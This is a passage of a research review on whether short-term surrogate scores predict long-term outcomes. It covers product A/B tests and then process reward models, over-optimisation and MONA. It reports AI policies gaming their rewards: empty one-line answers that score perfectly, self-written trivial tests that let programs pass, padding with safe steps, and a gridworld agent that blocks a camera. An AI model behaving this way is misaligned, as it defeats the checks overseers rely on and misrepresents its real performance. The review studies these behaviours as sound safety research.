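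They predicted each user's average over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. They estimated the weight for each day from either the same users' behaviour before the test or data from a similar test. They assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a statistically significant gain. The 14-day prediction and the 63-day result led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the prediction, 79% also qualified on the 63-day result (the precision). These made up 65% of all the versions that qualified on the 63-day result (the recall).

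The 95% is high largely because most versions made no clear difference. Together, the three percentages imply that only about one version in ten qualified for launch at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, roughly 96 would have qualified. The prediction would have correctly identified 62 of them, missed 34 and wrongly selected 17 others.

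However, the prediction never recommended a version that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need 53% more tests to make up for the missed winners, but that shorter tests could raise its testing capacity by as much as 300%. For a company with plenty of ideas to test, a quick surrogate that misses a third of the good ones can be better than a slow, accurate measurement.

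### Choosing discounts by predicted revenue

Netflix used its predictions to judge versions that people had designed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) instead had an algorithm choose actions to maximise a predicted outcome. Of the work reviewed here, theirs is the closest to training a policy on a surrogate.

*The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper cut the price for 806 of its roughly 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random, with higher odds for people who seemed likely to cancel. Yang and colleagues recorded what each subscriber read and paid over the next six months, and used older data to predict long-term revenue from these records. They then searched for the rule for offering discounts, based on subscribers' characteristics,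 that would bring in the most predicted revenue.

After 18 months they could compare this rule with one fitted to actual revenue. The rule based on predictions earned $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The two rules chose the same treatment for 72% of subscribers. Rules that maximised short-term revenue, over any period from one to six months, did not detectably beat offering no discounts. This is because a discount costs the newspaper about $15.50 within eight weeks, while the gain comes later, from people who would otherwise have cancelled.

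One month of data was too little even for the index, because the discount had not ended, so nobody had reacted to the price going back up. A developer who scores an advisor's plans in the first month might likewise miss what happens when an introductory offer expires.

Yang and colleagues estimate their method's total benefit at $4 million to $5 million over three years, including a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers. That estimate relies on the index's predictions of three-year revenue. The comparison with 18 months of actual revenue is stronger evidence, but the data don't rule out a loss of $24 per subscriber, which would matter to a newspaper.

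### How often effects change sign

*Evaluating for the long term* (August 2026) combines the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most did not regard sign reversals, where a change helps in the short run but hurts in the long run or vice versa, as a common problem. Researchers at Microsoft had looked for an experiment with a significant effect in one direction that later became significant in the other, and found none. An effect's size changes more often than its sign. At Pinterest, a feature that put notification badges on the app raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

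The experts suspected that published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a better story, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. Companies usually stop a test early when the results look very bad or very good, so the tests that run for months mostly have modest effects. Systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce, according to the report.

The documented reversals have a good deal in common:

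- Facebook began sending only its more relevant notifications. The time people spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook also removed several quality filters for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group.
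- Bing made its search results worse on purpose. Users spent more effort on refining their searches for the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Each change affected the quality of what people saw, and users took weeks or months to respond. The experts also named some pricing tests and aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Reversals may be rare among product changes overall but common among those that trade immediate appeal against quality.

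### Why a surrogate does not travel well

The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only for changes of the same class. A formula that predicts the long-term effect of notifications could be very misleading for a change to the ranking of posts, because the two affect users in different ways. Formulas also become less reliable over time, because a company that has already sent its most useful notifications will test different ones next year, and the old relationship may not apply to them.

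At least one participant thought that a broader measure combining several goals could work for different kinds of change. The report suggests reconciling the two views by asking whether two changes work through the same mechanism, whatever part of the product they belong to. If informative notifications and a better ranking both bring people back by showing them things they value, past tests of one may help predict the effects of the other.

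Past long-term tests are also a skewed sample. Companies reserve them for their most important changes and stop tests whose early results are extreme, so a new change may have a short-term effect far outside the range in which anyone has checked the surrogate. Few harmful changes have long-term records, so a surrogate that has proved accurate for improvements may be untested for harm.

Companies that lack enough long experiments often learn the relationship between short-term and long-term results from ordinary user data, as Athey and colleagues did with the other Californian counties. Two organisations at the workshop reported that decisions based on such formulas mostly matched decisions based on long-term results. But observational data was less reliable at the music service Pandora. For 21 months, Pandora randomly varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard, and researchers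 compared the true effects with estimates from observational data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when researchers used repeated measurements of the same listeners, detailed controls and several other standard corrections.

Confidence intervals for indices learned this way also tend to be too narrow because they account for chance but not for hidden common causes, so a company can be very confident in a wrong estimate.

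### When the surrogate and the outcome share their noise

Learning from experiments avoids hidden common causes only if the researcher handles chance correctly. Fitting a line to the long-run effect of each past experiment against its short-run effect can give badly wrong results, even with thousands of experiments.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the true effect of experiment $i$ on the surrogate, and suppose that its true effect on the outcome is $\theta\alpha_i$. Researchers see only the measured effects

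$$a_i = \alpha_i + u_i, \qquad b_i = \theta\alpha_i + v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are chance differences between the groups. The same people supply both measurements, so $u_i$ and $v_i$ rise and fall together. As the number of experiments grows, the slope of the fitted line approaches

$$\frac{\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

Suppose raising the surrogate does harm, with $\theta = -0.2$. Let the true effects have variance 1 and the noise variance 4, and let the two kinds of noise have covariance 3.2. The slope is then $(-0.2 + 3.2)/5 = 0.6$. The company would conclude that the surrogate is a good guide and launch changes that drive users away.

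*Evaluating for the long term* describes a simple check. Researchers shuffle the labels at random, so the "treated" group received nothing special, and fit the line again. All true effects are now zero, but the slope in the example is $3.2/4 = 0.8$, only because users who are active this week tend to be active next year.

Random splitting, which Bibaut and colleagues also use, removes the shared noise. If researchers measure the effect on the surrogate in one half of each experiment's users and the effect on the outcome in the other half, the covariance term disappears and the slope becomes

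$$\frac{\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)} = \frac{-0.2}{9} \approx -0.02.$$

The noise variance has doubled because each half has half as many users. The sign is now right, but noise in the surrogate still pulls the slope towards zero. To correct this, researchers can replace the denominator with the covariance between the surrogate's measured effects in the two halves. The two halves share only the true effects, so this covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) = 1$, and the slope takes its correct value of $-0.2$.

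Larger experiments also help, since both kinds of noise shrink as the groups grow. The same problem probably makes the Netflix result look better than it should, because Zhang and colleagues compared predictions and outcomes for the same users, and the first 14 days counted towards both. Predicting from one half of the users and measuring the 63-day effect in the other half would have been a stricter test.

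This problem would be severe for an AI developer. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the business advisor on 30 clients each. A version that happens to get well-run companies will produce high-scoring plans and high returns, whatever the training did. A chart of returns against scores for the 20 versions would slope upwards even if the scores were worthless.

### How hard anyone had pushed on the surrogate

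Most of the interventions in this record were only lightly selected for a high surrogate score. The doctors in CAST chose among three drugs and a few doses for each patient, and a Netflix test compared five or six versions on average. The algorithm at *The Boston Globe* did optimise a prediction, but it could only decide who got a discount. Reinforcement learning would select among many thousands of the advisor's plans, which can differ in far more ways than discounts can. The experts' finding that reversals are rare is therefore good evidence about ordinary product changes but weak evidence about a heavily trained policy.

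One workshop participant gave an example of how stronger pressure can lead to what the experts call metric gaming. A company notices that users who are active on day 7 of a test tend to be active on day 60 as well, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but only because of the notification, so it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

The successes also depended on outcomes that researchers could eventually measure. They needed nine years of employment records to know that six quarters were enough. The best surrogates were early measurements of the outcome itself, such as employment in the first 18 months or activity in the first two weeks. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that such surrogates are often hard to improve on. A supervisor's score for a business plan does not measure any of the plan's returns, and in that respect it is closer to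 the hospital checklists.

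## Training experiments in mathematics, where the final answer can be checked

Most experiments on the training question use mathematics, because researchers can check within seconds, using an answer key, whether training on step scores has improved the outcome $Y$. $Y$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Human readers can also count solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which can't be detected from an answer key.

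In most of the successful experiments below, the answer key also influenced training or labelling at some point, which limits what a developer without a key can learn from these experiments.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions line by line, which they count as process-based. Another started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its own final answers were correct. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Annotators then checked the reasoning for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

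| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
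| Reward for right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The systems in the first two rows gave wrong answers at similar rates, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning mistakes almost twice as often. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. This system correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the 6 and gave the right answer, 12. A reward based only on the final answer cannot penalise the faulty sentence, because the answer is correct.

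The figures for wrong reasoning are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The first two rows become 4.8% and 7.9% if we count only mistakes that both annotators flagged, and 18.0% and 31.7% if we count mistakes that either flagged. The second row is higher either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues also found that training on outcomes can teach a reward model to judge steps. They trained one reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. They attribute this to recognising a sound step being easier than working out the answer independently, and warn that the result may be specific to mathematics.

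The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to training a policy on process scores. At each step the model proposed 96 continuations, the reward model chose the best, and the policy learned to imitate the result. This training reduced the share of wrong final answers from 41.1% to 34.4% when the policy wrote a single solution per problem. But the annotators who labelled the steps could see a reference solution, and the step-trained reward model started from the parameters of the outcome-trained one. Uesato and colleagues also ran five rounds of training and kept the round with the fewest wrong final answers. A developer who couldn't observe outcomes could do none of these things. Choosing the best round matters most, because it protects against training for too long.

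Models also reach right answers by wrong methods on problems harder than grade-school ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines this on difficult science benchmarks, where a model can guess an answer and then check that it fits instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage this, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, but leaves the training experiment that would test the idea to later work.

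### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran a larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and many more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first mistake. This produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a process reward model to predict the labels, then multiplied its probabilities for each step to score the whole solution. For example, ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82.

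"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process reward model by having it choose among solutions written by GPT-4. For each of 500 held-out problems, the model picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions, and the pick was graded against the answer key. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew as the number of candidates increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, adding candidates made the outcome-trained model's picks slightly worse, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it mistakenly scored highly. The process reward model's picks did not get worse.

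This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: with step labels from the large model, with its single verdict on the whole solution, and with a check of the final answer. Training on step labels produced the reward model that selected solutions best at every dataset size. Training on the large model's whole-solution verdicts also worked better than training on the final-answer check, which gives full credit to flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

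The process reward model's advantage carried over to new questions. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. Its lead over the outcome-trained model is about 21 questions.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the near-tie in the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision performs better as the number of labels grows. They also note that safer methods often perform worse, but that process supervision, which they consider safer, performed better here.

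However, the researchers did not train a policy on the step scores. GPT-4 stayed fixed, and the reward model only chose among solutions that GPT-4 would have written anyway. The labels also depended on the answer key. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly sent them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In the small experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A supervisor of business plans could not use this method, because they would not know which plans had failed.

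### Where step labels come from

Human labels are expensive, so developers looked for a way to produce them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the standard method, which Math-Shepherd made popular. From a partial solution $s$, a language model writes $K$ different continuations, and the label is the share that reach the right answer:

$$\hat{q}(s) = \frac{\text{continuations from } s \text{ that end in the right answer}}{K}.$$

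If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. Later systems organise the continuations as a tree to reuse shared beginnings. *LeanPRM* (2026) classes these labels as process supervision derived from outcome signals. To produce such labels for the business advisor, a developer would therefore need the ten-year return at the end of each continuation.

Even with an answer key, the share of continuations that reach the right answer is not the same as the correctness of the step they start from. Suppose a solution moves from $x^2 = 9$ to $x = 3$ and overlooks $x = -3$. If the problem asks for $x^4$, every continuation can still reach 81, and the faulty step gets a perfect label. A sound first step in a very hard problem gets 0 if the model can never finish the solution. Zhenru Zhang and co-authors made the first point in a 2025 paper on the lessons of building process reward models. *Inducing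 Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* cites them for it and gives figures on how much the source of the labels can matter.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model does well both on solutions with errors and on solutions without them. The ProcessBench scores below are for two process reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

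| Source of step labels | Grade-school problems | Hardest olympiad problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Successful continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

The two label sets cover different problems and solutions, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect this pattern if continuations indicate correctness fairly well on easy problems and poorly on problems the model can seldom solve. Developers can improve continuation labels by combining them with a stronger model's judgement of each step. A Qwen reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained this way, averaged 78.3. A stronger model can judge steps without an answer key, so a developer without outcomes could still use its judgements, as well as human marks.

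DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons from DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to supply process rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model to keep up adds work. It instead used simple rules that rewarded correct final answers and the required format.

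*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking with a reward model that scored whole responses. Training on this model of helpfulness raised the reward while performance on complex reasoning got worse. DeepSeek's choice is evidence that outcome rewards are more practical where an answer key exists, but it doesn't give developers without an answer key an alternative.

### The rise and fall of the true score

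Over-optimisation is difficult to measure with human judges, because researchers would have to ask them about every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each small model while tracking both the small model's score, which was the surrogate, and the gold model's score, which was the outcome.

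As optimisation went on, the surrogate kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the first formula applies to picking the best of $n$ responses and the second to reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast the outcome improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gain wears off. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, say, best-of-$n$ selection peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 150 candidates, and all the gain is gone by $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

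Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly did better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but over-optimised no more. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

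The experiment scores whole responses, and its gold standard is itself a reward model. Still, only the gold curve peaks, so a developer who sees only the surrogate cannot tell when to stop. The curves also matter for Lightman and colleagues' result, because choosing the best of 1,860 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.5, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. A process reward model that is reliable for selection could therefore still fail in training.

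### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used open models to run the experiment that Lightman and colleagues had left for later. They trained a policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Its only reward was the score from a process reward model. The researchers recorded how many final answers were right but did not use this in training.

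The experiments used two process reward models. The first, from Skywork, has 1.5 billion parameters and estimates the chance of success after each step, so the reward for a solution was the score of its last step. The second, from Qwen, has 7 billion parameters and looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest score of any step.

| Process reward model | Reward during training | Right final answers |
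|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response contains no mathematics, but its lowest step score is perfect because the scoring penalises mistakes and not omissions.

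With the Skywork reward model, the policy wrote long and elaborate solutions that were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know how much of the higher reward came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not practised on, and had another language model reword them without changing the mathematics. If the reward depended only on the reasoning, rewording should leave it alone. The average reward was 0.246 for the policy before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording was

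$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Rewording does not lower scores much in general; in a separate test on ordinary solutions, with a larger Skywork model, it lowered them by 0.02 on average. The 43% that rewording removed therefore probably did come from the trained policy's style, though this result covers only one reward model and one policy. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content. Since almost no training answers were right, much of that content may have been incorrect mathematics that the reward model scored as correct.

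Some weaknesses were visible before any training. When the researchers showed the reward models solutions without the questions, average scores fell by just 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the larger Skywork model. They also searched for strings of text that raise the score of any flawed solution, and found some reward models far more vulnerable to these strings than others.

These results show that training on step scores can fail completely, but not how often it does. AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size, so it had little chance of earning reward through correct reasoning and was likely to learn tricks that raised its scores instead. The competition also sets only 30 problems a year. The experiment had no outcome reward to correct the policy, and no parallel run trained on final answers to show what it could have learned from the same problems. Uesato and colleagues'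 policy, which was much larger and worked on much easier problems, improved when trained on step scores.

Both experiments bear on the argument in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that checking steps rules out the shortcuts that outcome rewards permit. The argument assumes that a shortcut cannot produce steps that pass the check, but Tiwari and colleagues' policies found shortcuts whose steps did pass.

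### Why process reward models accept wrong steps

One cause is an imbalance in the labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a solution can contain many correct steps before its first mistake. A reward model that labeled every step correct would be right 73% of the time. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that training on such imbalanced data produces models that accept plausible mistakes. On the PRMBench test, a Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Another model, GenPRM, rejected 74% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52% of the correct ones.

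Accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting right work. Suppose a reward model simply passes or fails each solution, and a developer picks any solution that passes. If a share $p$ of all solutions is right, and the reward model passes every right solution and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then the chance that the chosen solution is right approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

as the number of candidates grows. With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, every 1,000 solutions include 100 right ones that pass and 180 wrong ones that pass. The choice is right 36% of the time, and more candidates do not help. If the reward model instead rejects half the right solutions but passes no wrong ones, the choice is always right once there are enough candidates to find one that passes.

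Agrawal and colleagues address this problem by training the reward model on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, so that it learns to score the correct one higher. To get difficult wrong steps without new human labels, they take later steps from the same solution and insert them too early. For example, a line that states the final root of an equation may be true, but it does not follow from a half-finished simplification. This increased their training data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. The share of wrong steps that the model accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, and the accuracy of best-of-$n$ selection rose by up to 33%. The model still accepts nearly half of the wrong steps, so there are many errors that a policy trained on its scores could exploit.

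### Padding, repairs and what a stress test can guarantee

How a developer combines step scores also affects how often a wrong solution outscores a correct one. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions to grade-school problems, made the answers wrong and added text to make the solutions more convincing. They counted a success when the score rose despite the wrong answer. Against a Qwen process reward model, adding sentences that appeared to check the work succeeded 44 times when they averaged the step scores, and once when they used the lowest score.

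Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.7. Adding four harmless steps with scores of 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, but the lowest score remains 0.1. Averaging therefore rewards a policy for padding its solution with safe steps. Taking the minimum removes that reward, but it encourages the policy to leave out risky steps. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write one empty sentence when it was scored this way.

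Shihab and Afrin then trained the reward model on the attacks they had found and attacked it again from scratch. The attacks' success rate fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The reward model was still as good as before at choosing among four solutions. Training on known attacks therefore helps, at least against edits of the same general kind.

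Repairing most categories of weakness does not guarantee that the worst one left is small. In a simulated set of weaknesses whose severity they knew, Shihab and Afrin repaired 96% of the categories, and the worst one left was still 62% as severe as the worst had been at the start. They prove that the share of categories covered cannot, by itself, limit the severity of the worst remaining weakness, which is the one that training steers a policy toward. Their tests also relied on an answer key to confirm that each edit had made a right solution wrong.

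Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a reward model more directly, by training a policy on it before deployment and seeing what the policy learns to do. They also suggest penalising fluent mistakes in training, and combining process scores with a check of the outcome. They have not tested these proposals. The last one requires an outcome that can be checked. A developer who cannot observe outcomes could run the training test only on a substitute task with an answer key, such as mathematics, and a reward model that passes there might still fail on business plans.

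*LeanPRM* ties the labels for steps in written proofs to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, so polished wording does not affect the check. The method requires each step to be stated in formal terms, which is feasible for a proof but not for a demand forecast.

### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Uesato and colleagues observed that outcome training teaches a model something about steps, and this has since become a method. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the language model writes out its thoughts and labels every step before giving a final verdict, and only the verdict earns a reward. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2. The older model trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

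Training improved step checking by 13.9 points with written thoughts, but by only 0.7 points in a sister model that gave labels and a verdict without writing anything first. The researchers explain that a model has to examine the steps if it cannot guess the verdict at a glance and if the correctness of the steps nearly determines the verdict. Where a model can guess, the benefit may not last. An older Qwen model kept getting better at verdicts while its step checking peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the mistake.

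Training improved the 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first error by 25 points, but it barely improved the model's choice of answers. When the model chose among eight solutions per problem, it was right 72.8% of the time before the training and 73.3% after it, perhaps because it already chose well. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

A developer with an archive of old business plans and their returns could try the same method on business advice. But the steps of a plan are far from determining its return, because events such as a competitor's price cuts or a boom can outweigh the quality of the plan. A model trained to predict returns could make better predictions by learning which industries did well in the archive, without learning to recognise good analysis.

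### Long-form writing, which has no answer key

*Breaking the Long Horizon* applies process supervision to long research reports. For each paragraph, the model being trained wrote eight candidates that continued the same text. An AI evaluator from Google scored each candidate on how well it followed the outline, fitted what came before and addressed the question. Each paragraph's score affected only the training on that paragraph. In the comparison group, the model received a single score for the finished document. Both groups used the same reinforcement-learning method and the same 6,163 training outlines.

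| Model | Before training | One score per document | Scores for each paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

The figures are overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. Part of the improvement came from assigning credit to the right paragraphs. The smaller Qwen model reached 34.2 when the researchers scored its paragraphs separately but then trained it on the total. In a separate comparison, scores peaked when they divided a report into six segments and fell with eight or ten. They attribute the drop to a loss of coherence across the document.

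The evaluator that supplied the training rewards also graded the test, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what that evaluator scores highly. The researchers checked this with a different AI evaluator, which ranked the methods in the same order, and with human annotators, who ranked the reports from the three versions (1 was best). The average human rank was 1.84 for paragraph-level training, 2.41 for document-level training and 2.72 for the untrained model. The human ranking is the stronger evidence because the annotators had no part in the training.

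The paper calls the single score for a whole document an outcome reward, but nobody had yet used the reports, so the experiment compares detailed with coarse process-based feedback. The results give good reason to think that scoring a business plan section by section would produce plans that readers prefer. The test scores covered completeness, insight, readability and how well a report followed its instructions. Neither these scores nor the human rankings measured what happened to anyone who acted on a report.

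## Training experiments with feedback given before or after consequences are known

Foresight feedback judges an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, a supervisor who rates a launch plan in the week the advisor writes it has to guess how the launch will go. Evaluators give hindsight feedback after seeing the consequences, whether real or simulated. Two proposals disagree about which is better to train on. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each step by an overseer's forecast of its usefulness and don't let later results affect that reward. In *RLHS*, a Princeton University paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show evaluators simulated consequences before asking for a rating.

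### Cutting the link from later rewards to earlier steps

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an undeserved reward takes at least two steps and neither would earn it alone. Suppose the business advisor spends one week choosing the targets for a launch and the next week writing a plan, which the supervisor scores against those targets. Easy targets make the second week's score higher. Scoring both weeks separately does not prevent this, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards for the steps that follow. In state $s_i$ it favours the action $a_i$ with the highest

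$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the step's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may ask the agent to explain the step, or may spend weeks researching it, but may not look at what it led to. The objective no longer sums over later steps, so the advisor gains nothing in the first week from making the second week easier, unless the supervisor thinks at the time that easy targets are a good idea. Approval is a form of reward shaping, but the bonuses do not cancel out because MONA never sums them over the whole task.

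Farquhar and colleagues define an agent as having a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could bring more reward. They prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing a step has this incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has the incentive only over the state that the step itself affects, the immediate reward and the approval. Training with MONA therefore stops favouring steps that set up a later score, but it still favours steps that make the overseer think well of them.

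In the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend this tradeoff. They argue that people can judge one action more easily than a long plan, and that one action can do less damage, provided that developers keep the steps small. They also say that the method offers no guarantees, because each step of a multi-step hack might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired goals of its own that it pursues without any incentive from training.

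### A model that writes its own tests

The test-writing experiment resembles the example of the advisor's targets. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved short programming problems by first writing ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then writing the program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used a separate set of better tests to measure how good the programs were.

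The researchers trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The ordinary models earned more of the observed reward but did worse on the held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, one ordinary model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary models switched to writing programs that returned a constant.

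The score for the tests ignored coverage under both methods. This did little harm under MONA, because narrow tests earned no more than broad ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, narrow tests made the next reward easier to get, so training pushed the model to write them. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it will keep tracking the outcome, because that depends partly on what else the training algorithm adds to the score.

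The experiment demonstrates this mechanism but does not show how common it is, because Farquhar and colleagues built the gap in on purpose. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement, and they believe this subtly affected what it learned. The length penalty favored the trivial solution, since returning a list takes fewer characters than sorting it. Under MONA, the model could still use a single-step hack, writing a program that listed the expected output for each test and returned it, and in some runs it did. The length penalty removed the advantage of this hack, which MONA itself did not discourage.

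### How accurate the overseer's foresight has to be

The error in a supervisor's score for a business plan is unknown, but researchers can set the error themselves in a small simulated world. Farquhar and colleagues did this with a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent's task is to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for every step, so blocking the camera earns nearly twice the reward of doing the task properly.

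The researchers calculated the value of every state for an agent that does the task as intended. They added random errors with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ and used the result as the overseer's approval. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent is trained to maximise reward, from 1 (which is MONA) to the full 50.

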